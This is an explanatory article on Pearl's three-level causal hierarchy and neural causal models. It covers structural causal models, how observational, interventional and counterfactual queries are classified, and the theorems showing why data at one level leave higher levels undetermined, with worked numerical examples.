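# Which causal questions a neural causal model can answer: observational, interventional and counterfactual queries

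## Causal models, the three levels of question, and neural causal models

A causal model describes mathematically how the variables in a system affect one another, such as how a dose of medicine changes blood pressure or how a price changes sales. A neural causal model describes these effects with neural networks, which are flexible functions with many adjustable parameters that a computer fits to data.

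The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted the questions that causal models are built to answer into three levels. Level 1, the observational level, concerns what one thing indicates about another when nobody interferes, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Level 2, the interventional level, concerns the results of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Level 3, the counterfactual level, concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known, and what would have happened in it had something been different. An example is whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

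Confusing the levels can lead to bad decisions. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) uses the old example of storks. Regions of Europe with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model that predicts births from storks will be fairly accurate. It would still be a poor guide for a government that hoped to raise the birth rate by importing storks, because the effect of importing them is a level 2 question and the model's predictions only answer level 1 questions.

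### Structural causal models

Behind all three levels stands one formal object, the structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from a set of variables that the model explains, a set of background variables that it leaves unexplained, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The function for a variable V has the form

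V := f(PA, U)

where PA stands for the direct causes of V (its "parents") and U for its noise term. The noise term is an unobserved input that stands for everything about a case that the model leaves out. The sign := marks the equation as one-way: the right side produces the left, and not the reverse. Another word for such a function is a mechanism.

All the randomness in an SCM comes from the noise terms. Once they have values, the functions determine everything else, so one setting of the noise terms represents one case, such as a particular patient with all their unrecorded characteristics.

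Every SCM has a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. The graph shows which variables enter which function but not the shape of the functions, so it is much easier to draw up than the SCM itself. A doctor may be confident that age affects blood pressure without knowing the formula.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to the value x from outside the system. In the SCM, it replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function and the noise distribution unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X. This assumes that the mechanism for X can be replaced without disturbing the others.

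Unobserved confounding occurs when two variables in a model have a common cause that the model does not include. In an SCM, it appears as noise that two functions share, or as noise terms that depend on each other. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of hidden dice, of which an observer sees only the sum and the difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6, but it is certain to be zero if the sum is two. The two numbers are related because both depend on the dice. Neither causes the other, so misreporting the sum as two would leave the probability of a zero difference at 1/6. A model that assumes no unobserved confounding is called Markovian.

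### One example at three levels

Suppose that Z is the quality of the soil in a field, X the amount of fertiliser that the farmer spreads, and Y the harvest, all measured as deviations from an average. Farmers in this example spread more on better soil. Let Z, U_X and U_Y be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

X := Z + U_X

Y := 2X + 3Z + U_Y

A query is a precisely stated question to a causal model. The level 1 query E[Y | X=1] is the average harvest among fields that happened to receive one unit more fertiliser than average. With X=1, the second equation gives Y = 2 + 3Z + U_Y. The noise term U_Y has nothing to do with X, so it still averages 0. Soil quality is another matter, because a field with a lot of fertiliser probably has good soil. Since X is the sum of two independent and equally variable parts, half of its deviation comes on average from Z:

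E[Z | X=1] = Cov(Z, X) / Var(X) = 1/2

The answer is therefore 2 + 3 × 1/2 = 3.5.

Spreading one extra unit of fertiliser on every field, whatever the soil, is an intervention, and the level 2 query is E[Y | do(X=1)]. The intervention replaces the function X := Z + U_X with X := 1, so the amount of fertiliser no longer depends on the soil. Z then averages 0, as it does over all fields, and the answer is 2 + 3 × 0 + 0 = 2. The observational answer was 1.5 higher because it included the contribution of good soil. An analyst with records of soil quality could remove that contribution by comparing fields of equal soil quality and averaging the results. Without those records, Z would be an unobserved confounder.

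An example of a level 3 question is what the harvest of one particular field with Z=1, X=1 and Y=6 would have been if the farmer had spread only the average amount (X=0). The calculation has three steps.

1. **Abduction** works back from the observations to the noise terms that could have produced them. Here U_X = 1 − 1 = 0, and U_Y = 6 − 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 1.
2. **Action** replaces the function for X with the constant, X := 0.
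3. **Prediction** runs the altered model with the noise terms from the abduction step: Y = 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 4.

So the field would have yielded 4 instead of 6. The average yield under do(X=0) is 0 over all fields and 3 over fields with this field's soil. The remaining unit is U_Y, something favourable about this field that the records reflect only through its harvest. Abduction recovers U_Y, and the two lower levels have no equivalent step. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the three steps in terms of time: abduction explains the past, action changes history as little as the hypothesis requires, and prediction works out the consequences.

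In this field the evidence left exactly one possible value for each noise term. Evidence often leaves many possible values, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over them. A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, in which every variable is yes or no, illustrates this. A quarter of a population has an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs in 95% of the resistant people and in nobody else. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the others. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

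| Level | Query | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients who took the drug | 0.74 |
| 1 | Patients who did not take it | 0.32 |
| 2 | Everyone, if all had to take the drug | 0.25 |
| 2 | Everyone, if nobody could take it | 0.40 |
| 3 | Untreated patients who died, had they taken the drug | 0.02 |
| 3 | Untreated patients who survived, had they taken the drug | 0.11 |

The drug looks excellent at level 1 but does harm on average at level 2. The level 3 figures show that the doctors were right to withhold the drug, because it would have killed most of the patients who didn't get it. The figure of 0.02 comes from abduction, which here means working out how common resistance is among untreated patients who died. These patients make up 48.3% of the population, and the resistant ones among them make up only 1.05% of the population, so the share is 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%. Only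 those resistant patients would have lived with the drug. No trial could have produced this number directly, because a patient who died untreated can't also be observed with treatment.

### Where the hierarchy came from

The ideas behind the hierarchy predate it. In the 1940s, economists had the idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold described this as "wiping out" the equation. Pearl has said that he learned how to connect this operation with graphs from a slide the philosopher Peter Spirtes presented at a 1991 congress in Uppsala. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, distinguished P(y | X=x), the probability of y when X=x is observed, from P(y | do(X=x)), the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at x. In 1995, Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* gave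 a method for evaluating counterfactuals in the kind of models economists used.

Pearl set out the three levels in the first chapter of his book *Causality* in 2000. They reached a general audience in 2018 as the "ladder of causation" in *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie. An undated note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, explains that the levels are ordered because anyone who can answer counterfactual queries can also answer interventional ones, and anyone who can answer interventional queries can also answer observational ones, but being able to answer queries at a lower level is not enough to answer those at a higher level.

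Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard formalized the hierarchy in 2020, naming it after Pearl and defining each level by the expressions it permits. Level 1 has ordinary probabilities. Level 2 adds probabilities under one intervention at a time. Level 3 adds joint probabilities under several interventions, which may be incompatible, such as the probability that a patient would die without the drug and survive with it. They also proved that the levels almost never collapse into one another.

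The case for treating counterfactuals as a separate level is mathematical, because two SCMs can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the separate level in his 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, arguing that nobody can think causally without also thinking counterfactually. This may well be true of human thought, but the mathematical distinction does not depend on how people think.

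### Neural networks as mechanisms

For most of this history, analysts wrote the functions in an SCM as linear or logistic regressions, which suit every type of variable and have interpretable coefficients. But as Sick and Dürr (2025) point out in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, these regressions give biased results whenever the true relationship has a different shape from the one the analyst assumed. Neural networks can fit relationships of almost any shape, but they are hard to interpret, and most neural causal models handle only continuous variables. Sick and Dürr's system also accepts binary and ordinal variables, but with such data it can answer questions only up to level 2.

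Another motive for using neural networks as mechanisms was to model images. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, argued that linear mechanisms work well enough for single numbers but not for data such as brain scans. Researchers had already begun to use networks as mechanisms. Goudet (2017), in *Learning Functional Causal Models with Generative Neural Networks*, for example, trained networks to generate data resembling the observed data, partly to work out which way the causal arrows point. According to Pawlowski and colleagues, such models could handle interventions but could not produce counterfactuals because they had no workable method of abduction. They designed a model with such a method and applied it to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to generate images of how a given person's brain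 would look at a different age.

Nobody can check such a picture against the truth, so they also ran a test on handwritten digits in which they had themselves made thicker strokes cause brighter images. Three models predicted what each digit would have looked like with a thicker stroke. The model with the correct causal graph was off by 17.6 per pixel on average. The two models with wrong graphs did worse despite their flexible networks. The one that lacked the effect of thickness on brightness was off by 31.8, and the one in which neither property affected the image was off by 41.6.

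A neural causal model is any causal model whose mechanisms are neural networks. In the general design, described in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), each variable has its own network, which receives the outputs of its parents' networks and some random noise. Two networks share their noise exactly when their variables have a hidden common cause. To intervene on a variable, the user sets its value directly instead of running its network. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower class, the NCM, which uses feedforward networks (networks that pass information in one direction, from input to output) and noise drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1.

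Xia and colleagues proved that a set of neural networks will not necessarily learn the true SCM, however much observational data they are trained on, even though a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Many different sets of networks can reproduce the same observations perfectly and still disagree about interventions, so the analyst has to add assumptions, usually in the form of a causal graph.

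Some recent systems do without explicit mechanisms. The causal foundation models that Stith and colleagues review are trained on many causal problems and can then estimate an effect from a new dataset without further training. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for counterfactuals about individuals. These systems are not neural causal models in the sense above, because they have no separate function for each variable that a user could replace. They still need assumptions. CAFE assumes that noise is added to the effect of the causes, and Han and colleagues show that even under this assumption, different graphs can fit the same data and imply different outcomes for the same individual.

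The fertiliser example was easy because its functions and noise distributions were known from the start, which is almost never true in practice. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, reviewed the neural methods then available and found that they rest on different assumptions and come with different guarantees, even though all of them aim at counterfactuals. Before computing anything, a user therefore has to judge whether the model can answer the query. That depends on the level of the query, on whether the model's design can represent an answer at that level, and on whether the data and the assumptions determine a single answer.

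## Deciding which level a question belongs to

The wording of a question is a poor guide to its level. "What if the farmer had used less fertiliser?" may be about the average over all fields (level 2) or about one field that has already been harvested (level 3). Technical names can mislead too. Counterfactual parity, a measure of fairness in automated decisions, compares the acceptance rate if everyone belonged to one group with the rate if everyone belonged to another. Wu and Wang (2026) place it at level 2 in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*.

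Writing the question in symbols removes most of the ambiguity. Y_{X=0} stands for the value Y would have if someone set X to 0, which statisticians call a potential outcome. P(Y_{X=0}) means the same as P(Y | do(X=0)), but subscripts allow several interventions in one expression. Each subscript stands for a different world, meaning a run of the SCM with the same noise terms but a different intervention. Variables without a subscript belong to the actual world.

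### A procedure for classifying queries

1. Write the query as a probability or an average, with a subscript on every variable whose value belongs to an imagined world.
2. Split the expression into simpler terms where arithmetic allows, and count the worlds in each term. If only the actual world appears, the query is at level 1. If some term has an imagined world but no term has more than one world, it is at level 2.
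3. If a term still combines an imagined world with facts from the actual one, check whether the imagined change could have altered those facts. If it could not, they hold in both worlds, so they can take the same subscript and the term has only one world after all. If it could, the query is at level 3. So is any query that combines two imagined worlds in a term that won't split.

Some expressions look like level 3 queries but can be split into level 2 terms. The average treatment effect, E[Y_{X=1} − Y_{X=0}], is one of these, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The probability that treatment leaves a person better off, P(Y_{X=1} > Y_{X=0}), cannot be split, so it is at level 3. "The median effect" could be at either level. The difference between the median outcome with treatment and the median outcome without it is at level 2, while the median of the individual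 differences is at level 3.

The check on conditioning depends on a convention. Bareinboim and colleagues read P(Y | do(X=x), Z=z) as a statement entirely about the world after the intervention, so Z=z describes that world too. This makes a large difference if X affects Z, and none otherwise. In the fertiliser example, E[Y | do(X=0), Y=6] averages over fields that yield 6 after the intervention, so its value is 6 in any model. For the field that yielded 6 with one extra unit of fertiliser, the expected yield without that unit is E[Y_{X=0} | X=1, Z=1, Y=6], which came to 4. A causal graph is enough for this check, because an intervention on X can alter only X and the variables downstream of it.

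Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, argued that most practical decisions involve the harder kind of conditioning. A doctor usually considers a treatment because of symptoms, and the treatment could change those symptoms. A model can avoid this problem by treating a symptom on different days as separate variables. A drug that a patient takes tomorrow cannot alter today's fever, so in such a model the chance that someone with a fever today would recover after taking the drug tomorrow is a level 2 query. Pearl answered that this would require a detailed model over time, or dated records for every set of observations that might matter.

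### Subgroup averages and individuals

The most common mistake is to treat the average for a narrow subgroup as a fact about each of its members. In the fertiliser example, E[Y | do(X=0), Z=1] is 3, the average harvest of fields with soil quality 1 when nobody spreads extra fertiliser. This query is at level 2 because fertiliser doesn't change the soil variable. The particular field in the example has the same soil but would have yielded 4 without the extra fertiliser. That query is at level 3 because it also conditions on the field's actual harvest of 6, which the fertiliser affected. Recording more about each field would narrow the subgroups, but some fields would still differ from their subgroup's average as long as the noise term varied within it.

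Whether to treat someone can depend on whether the decision uses the average effect or individual effects. Wu and Wang imagine ten people with the same recorded characteristics and an average benefit from treatment of 0.1. Five gain 1 and five lose 0.8. A rule that treats everyone whose subgroup has a positive average benefit would treat all ten and harm five of them.

In another of Wu and Wang's examples, survival rises from 40% without treatment to 60% with it in each of two subgroups. In one subgroup, treatment saves 20% of people and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A randomized trial would produce the same results in both subgroups, including the same average effect. The percentages saved and killed are level 3 quantities, and even someone who knew them could not tell which people treatment would save and which it would kill.

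### The effect of treatment on the treated

A hospital may want to know how much a drug helped the patients who took it, rather than how much it would help patients in general. This is the effect of treatment on the treated. The difficult term in it is E[Y_{X=0} | X=1], the average outcome the treated patients would have had without treatment. In the fertiliser example, fields with X=1 have an average soil quality of 1/2, so their average outcome without the extra unit would have been 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, whereas the average over all fields under do(X=0) is 0.

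The procedure puts this query at level 3, because it conditions on X=1 and the imagined change sets X to 0. Wu and Wang put it at level 2, because it compares two averages within one group and does not involve how the two outcomes are related in a single person. They accept that other conventions give a different level, and note that the choice does not affect how to estimate the effect.

The drug example shows why the case is borderline. We can combine a trial with ordinary records to work out what would have happened to untreated patients if they had taken the drug. If everyone took the drug, 25% of the population would survive. In ordinary practice, 29% of the population take it, and those who take it and survive make up 21.5% of the population. The other 3.5% who would survive must come from the 71% who do not take it, so about 5% of the untreated would have survived with the drug.

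The subtraction works because there are only two options. With three, it leaves one equation with two unknowns, so two models can agree on levels 1 and 2 and still differ on level 3. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example with three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each day a casino gives one machine a good chance of paying out (0.6), one an average chance (0.4) and one a bad chance (0.2). A customer picks a machine, X, and wins or loses, Y. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts the customer's choice from their mood and always gives the predicted machine the average chance. In her model each choice is equally likely, and the chances of winning are as follows.

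| Machine the customer would pick | Chance on machine 0 | Chance on machine 1 | Chance on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If we only observe customers on the machines they picked, we see the diagonal cells, all of which are 0.4. Randomly assigning customers to machines gives the average of each column, which is also 0.4. For machine 0, the average is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4.

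Now suppose the data scientist is wrong and the casino ignores its customers. The true causal graph is then a single arrow from X to Y with no hidden common cause. At level 2, this graph implies that P(Y_{X=x}) equals P(Y | X=x) and that forcing a win or a loss does not change the choice of machine. Her model meets both conditions, so no ordinary experiment on these two variables could show that it conflicts with the graph. At level 3, the graph also implies that a customer's own choice carries no information about what another machine would have paid them. P(Y_{X=0}=1 | X=2), the chance that a customer who picked machine 2 would have won on machine 0, should therefore be 0.4, but in her model it is 0.6.

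The discrepancy comes from the customer's mood, which enters both functions in her model and so acts as a hidden common cause. Its effects happen to cancel in every column. An analyst who checked the model against all the graph's level 2 requirements would still get the wrong answer for a customer who wondered about changing machines.

### Direct effects and probabilities of causation

Suppose that X is an applicant's sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), M their qualifications and Y whether they get a job. Sex may affect hiring directly, through the employer's prejudice, or indirectly, through access to education. The natural direct effect isolates the direct path. It is the change in the hiring rate if the employer treated women as men while their qualifications stayed as they are for women:

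E[Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}}] − E[Y_{X=0}]

The first term has one subscript inside another. Summing over the possible qualifications m brings out the worlds it contains:

P(Y_{X=1, M_{X=0}} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{X=1, M=m} = y, M_{X=0} = m)

Each probability on the right involves both a world with X=1 and a world with X=0, and it does not split into probabilities that each involve only one of these worlds. The natural direct effect therefore belongs to level 3.

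The similar-sounding controlled direct effect, E[Y | do(X=1, M=m)] − E[Y | do(X=0, M=m)], gives everyone the same qualifications m. Each term involves only one world, so the effect is at level 2. It measures a different effect, so it is not a substitute. Wu and Wang point out that it makes sense only if someone could set M from outside, and it is hard to say what assigning qualifications to people would involve. Another level 2 alternative, the separable effect, divides the treatment into parts that act along different paths and changes one part at a time. These parts must correspond to something real.

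The probability that a cause was necessary and sufficient is P(Y_{X=1}=1, Y_{X=0}=0), the share of people who would have the outcome with the cause and not without it. It combines outcomes from two imagined worlds, so it clearly belongs to level 3. In the drug example, treatment would save the people with natural resistance who would die untreated, or 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of the population. It would kill the people without resistance who would survive untreated, or 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5%. A trial would show only the difference, a fall in survival of 15 percentage points. Analysts who read a trial result as the share of people saved are assuming that the treatment harms nobody. Without that or a similar assumption, a trial generally gives only a range for that share.

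Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. The corresponding query is the probability of necessity, P(Y_{X=0}=0 | X=1, Y=1), which conditions on the outcome. For the drug it is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the patients who took it and survived would have died without it.

### Finer divisions of the hierarchy

Level 3 queries vary widely in difficulty, and two recent schemes subdivide them. Wu and Wang classify queries by what they require. Level 2 queries require only marginal distributions, the distribution of each potential outcome by itself. The easier level 3 queries require the joint distribution, which describes how a person's potential outcomes are related, or a nested expression like the one for the natural direct effect. The harder ones require the outcome of a particular individual. The full set of individual outcomes determines the joint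 distribution, which determines the marginal distributions, but the reverse does not hold.

Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, divide the level by what an experiment could in principle measure. They use a procedure called counterfactual randomization, in which the experimenter records what a person would have chosen and then assigns the treatment at random. For example, a doctor might ask patients which drug they would take before a trial allocates one. This procedure directly measures the effect of treatment on the treated, which Yang and Bareinboim place at level 2.25. It would also settle the dispute about the slot machines. The casino's customers could name a machine and then play one drawn at random. If the data scientist were right, those who named machine 2 and drew machine 0 would win 60% of the time.

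At level 2.5, the experimenter can set X to one value for some of its effects and to another value for others. The natural direct effect is a level 2.5 query. For example, a researcher who changes the name on a CV changes the sex the employer perceives but not the applicant's qualifications. No such experiment can answer a query that depends on the value of the same outcome variable in two worlds.

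| Query | Counting worlds | Wu and Wang | Yang and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, in a population or a subgroup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Natural direct effect | 3 | 3 (nested) | 2.5 |
| Probability of a necessary and sufficient cause | 3 | 3 (joint) | 3 |
| Outcome for one individual, given what happened | 3 | 3 (individual) | 3 |

Yang and Bareinboim also rank the assumptions that a causal graph can express. For example, a graph might show a diet X affecting both weight Z and cholesterol Y, with no other arrows and no hidden common causes. At level 1, the graph implies only that weight and cholesterol are independent among people on the same diet. At level 2, it also implies facts about trials, such as P(Y | do(X=x)) = P(Y | X=x). Level 2.25 adds the assumption that the diet a person would choose, their weight on diet x and their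 cholesterol on diet x are independent. Level 2.5 extends this independence to cases where the weight and cholesterol are for different diets. The full level 3 model adds assumptions about the same person's weight on both diets at once, which no known experiment can test.

Models at higher levels can answer more queries, but their assumptions are harder to refute. Yang and Bareinboim therefore recommend the weakest model that can answer the query. A full level 3 model would also give the natural direct effect, but the analyst would have to make untestable assumptions that the calculation does not need.

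### Doubts about the levels

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) pointed out that nobody can observe counterfactuals or check the assumptions analysts make about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He thought counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of actions. He distinguished questions about the effect of a cause, such as "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?", from questions about the cause of an effect, such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" The second question requires P(Y_{X=0}=1 | X=1, Y=0), where X=1 means taking aspirin and Y=1 means having a headache. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to questions of this kind, but warned that analysts must qualify their answers according to what data can support.

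Pearl replied that ordinary scientific laws have counterfactual content too. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current, and people accept this even though a resistor can't carry two currents at once. He also read the second aspirin question as a prediction that someone whom aspirin has helped should be more likely than average to benefit from it at the next headache. Researchers could test this by following people through many headaches.

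This answers Dawid only where the relevant conditions stay the same from one occasion to the next. Pearl acknowledged that his test assumes stable personal characteristics, and thought that assumption could be tested in principle. But if aspirin worked on Monday because of something peculiar to Monday, we can learn little about that effect from Tuesday's headache, and a patient who has died cannot be tested again. Counterfactual randomization is a better answer for the effect of treatment on the treated, which an experiment can measure without repetition. For the probability of a necessary and sufficient cause, Dawid's point largely stands. Wu and Wang likewise regard assumptions about how potential outcomes are related as untestable from observed data, and suggest that analysts should often report a range instead of a single number.

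Tim Maudlin's objection to a separate counterfactual level was a doubt about whether level 2 is possible without level 3. In Boston Review, he imagined someone holding a fragile Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around. The person keeps hold of the lamp because they see that letting go to swat the fly would break it. They must then accept that the lamp would have shattered had they let go, which is a level 3 statement.

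Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a post on his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He agreed that people can describe interventions in counterfactual terms but said they do not have to. For averages over a population, erasing the arrows into the treatment and computing with the altered graph is enough, and a randomized trial can check the result. But some counterfactuals cannot be translated into do() expressions, including those about direct effects and about whether a drug caused a particular death.

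The two levels seem inseparable in the lamp example because a dropped lamp is practically certain to shatter. If every dropped lamp shatters, this one would have shattered too. If only half of them did, the level 2 probability would be 0.5, and we couldn't tell from it whether this particular lamp would have shattered.

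## Why fitting one level leaves the next undetermined

The lamp example shows a gap between levels 2 and 3. There is a similar gap between levels 1 and 2, since a complete record of what happens when nobody interferes usually doesn't determine what would happen if somebody did. An example with a few coins shows both gaps.

### Two coins that always match

Suppose two coins, X and Y, always match in a long series of observations. Half the time both are 0, and half the time both are 1. At least three SCMs produce exactly these data. In each, U is a fair coin flip.

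| Model | Functions | Chance that Y=1 after do(X=1) | Chance that X=1 after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | X := U, Y := X | 1 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin sets both | X := U, Y := U | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X copies Y | Y := U, X := Y | 0.5 | 1 |

If Y copies X, then do(X=1) makes Y equal to 1 as well. If a hidden coin sets both, Y still depends on the coin after do(X=1), so it is 1 only half the time. More observations would not help choose between these models, because they would only confirm that X and Y match.

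A causal effect can also exist without showing up in observational data. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients recover whether or not they were treated, so treatment X and recovery Y are independent in the records. The treatment may do nothing, but the same records could also result from a process with two hidden fair coins, U1 and U2. Doctors treat only the patients whose coins match. A patient recovers if U1 is 1, or if U1 is 0, U2 is 1 and they are treated. The second condition is never met in the records, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. If doctors treated everyone, a quarter of patients would meet it, and the recovery rate would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

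### Two models that agree on every experiment

Experiments would settle all of these cases, but they cannot always settle a level 3 query. Let X and U be independent fair coins, so that their four combinations are equally likely. Suppose one model has Y := U and another has Y := X xor U, where xor gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

| X | U | Y if Y := U | Y if Y := X xor U |
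|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time, so the observations are the same. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, and setting Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1. The models therefore agree on every query at levels 1 and 2.

In a case where X=0 and Y=0, the two models give definite but opposite answers about what Y would have been if X had been 1. Abduction gives U=0 in both models. With X changed to 1, the first model gives Y=0, and the second gives Y = 1 xor 0 = 1.

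If X is a treatment and Y is recovery, the treatment has no effect in the first model. In the second, it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment killed them.

Answers in between are possible too. Suppose the xor rule applies to a share p of the population and the rule Y := U to everyone else, independently of X and U. Every experiment still gives the same results. In the case with X=0 and Y=0, the probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 is p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Counterfactual randomization would not narrow this down either, because the value X would have taken naturally carries no information about U or about which rule applies.

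### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. In their terms, a level "collapses" to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. If level 2 collapsed to level 1, for example, observations alone would determine the result of every intervention. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the set of SCMs for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. So answering queries at one level generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

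Measure is a general term for length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random at the square has zero probability of landing exactly on the line. The theorem applies the same idea to SCMs. If the variables have finitely many possible values, a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 can record all of an SCM's answers at level 3, which determine its answers at the lower levels. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points at which a collapse occurs have zero volume in that space. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being one in which a collapse occurs.

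A collapse can occur even though its probability is zero. In the model where Y copies X, level 3 collapses to level 2. Once experiments have shown that Y always equals whatever value X is set to, there can be no case in which Y would have done anything else. The same is true of the lamp that is certain to shatter. Mechanisms this reliable are rare among all mathematically possible ones but common in things people design, such as light switches, so an analyst may meet exceptions more often than "almost never" suggests. Level 2 never collapses to level 1, because for every SCM there is another that matches all of its observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

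The proof constructs these rival models. For levels 1 and 2, if some variable in the true SCM depends on another, the proof uses a rival in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones, like the hidden coin that sets both X and Y. This rival reproduces the observations, but none of its observed variables affects another. If the true SCM has no such dependence, the rival adds an effect that the observations do not reveal, as in the treatment example.

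It is harder to show that level 2 leaves level 3 undetermined, because the rival model has to reproduce the result of every possible experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues build such a rival for their hypertension drug example by changing which outcomes go together in the same person. In the original model, some patients would survive only if they had hypertension, because their doctors would then give them the drug. Others would survive only if they did not have it, because their doctors do the reverse. The rival model removes 0.5% of the population from each group and adds 0.5% who survive either way and 0.5% who die either way.

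The number of people who would survive if everyone had hypertension is unchanged, and so is the number who would survive if nobody had it. No experiment could detect the change, but the share of people who would survive in both situations has risen by half a percentage point. Such rearrangements are possible whenever some randomness remains in how the variables are related, which is true of nearly all SCMs.

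### Why flexible networks do not close the gap

Flexible networks can at least represent the true SCM. Xia and colleagues proved that the NCM class is expressive at level 3, meaning that for every SCM whose variables have finitely many values, some NCM gives exactly the same answers at all three levels.

Their example is a study of whether people eat a diet rich in vegetables and whether they have high blood pressure. Each person's blood pressure can respond to diet in four ways: it may be high on both diets, on neither, only on the diet rich in vegetables, or only on the diet poor in them. Six of the eight possible combinations of response type and actual diet occur in the true SCM. To reproduce this SCM, the NCM divides the interval from 0 to 1 into six pieces whose lengths equal the probabilities of the combinations. The NCM draws a random number from the interval, and its networks map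 the piece containing that number to a diet and a response type.

Building this NCM required knowing the true SCM. A network trained on observations would have only the following data.

| Diet | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables | 13% | 30% |
| Many vegetables | 35% | 21% |

Xia and colleagues built several NCMs that reproduce these figures exactly but give different estimates of how many people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a lot of vegetables.

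| Model | High blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables |
|---|---|
| The true SCM | 47% |
| NCM in which diet affects blood pressure and there is no hidden common cause | 38% |
| NCM in which blood pressure affects diet | 52% |
| NCM designed to make the answer as high as possible | 65% |

The range is wide because about 44% of the people eat few vegetables, and the data contain no information about their blood pressure on the other diet. If all of them would have high blood pressure on that diet, the total would be 21% + 44% = 65%. If none would, the total would be 21%.

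Training adjusts a network until its output matches the data, and all of these NCMs match it perfectly. Which one training reaches may depend on details such as the network's random starting parameters. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

Xia and colleagues call the general result the Neural Causal Hierarchy Theorem. For almost every SCM, some NCM matches it at a lower level and differs from it at a higher one. The proof starts from the original Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which guarantees a second SCM that matches the first at the lower level but not at the higher one. Because NCMs can represent every SCM, some NCM gives the same answers as the second SCM.

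The flexibility of the class is part of the difficulty, because a class that contains the true model for every possible system also contains all the rival models that fit the same data. A narrower class might contain only one model that fits, but that model's answer would be correct only if the excluded models were wrong, and the data could not establish that.

These proofs are for variables with finitely many values, but the problem also arises with continuous variables. Suppose the farmer in the fertiliser example kept no records of soil quality. A model with Y := 3.5X + W, where W is independent normal noise with variance 5.5, gives the same joint distribution of fertiliser and harvest as the true function, Y := 2X + 3Z + U_Y. But the model predicts that spreading one extra unit of fertiliser on every field would raise the average harvest by 3.5, when the true effect is 2.

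### What assumptions can add

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from lower-level data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, because assumptions can rule out rival models. Someone who knows that X affects Y, and that the two have no hidden common cause, can discard two of the three models of the matching coins, and the remaining model gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1.

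The answer is reliable only if the assumption is correct. In the diet example, an analyst who assumed that diet affects blood pressure and that there is no hidden common cause would get a single answer, 38%. The true SCM does have a hidden common cause, so the correct figure is 47%, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the observations.

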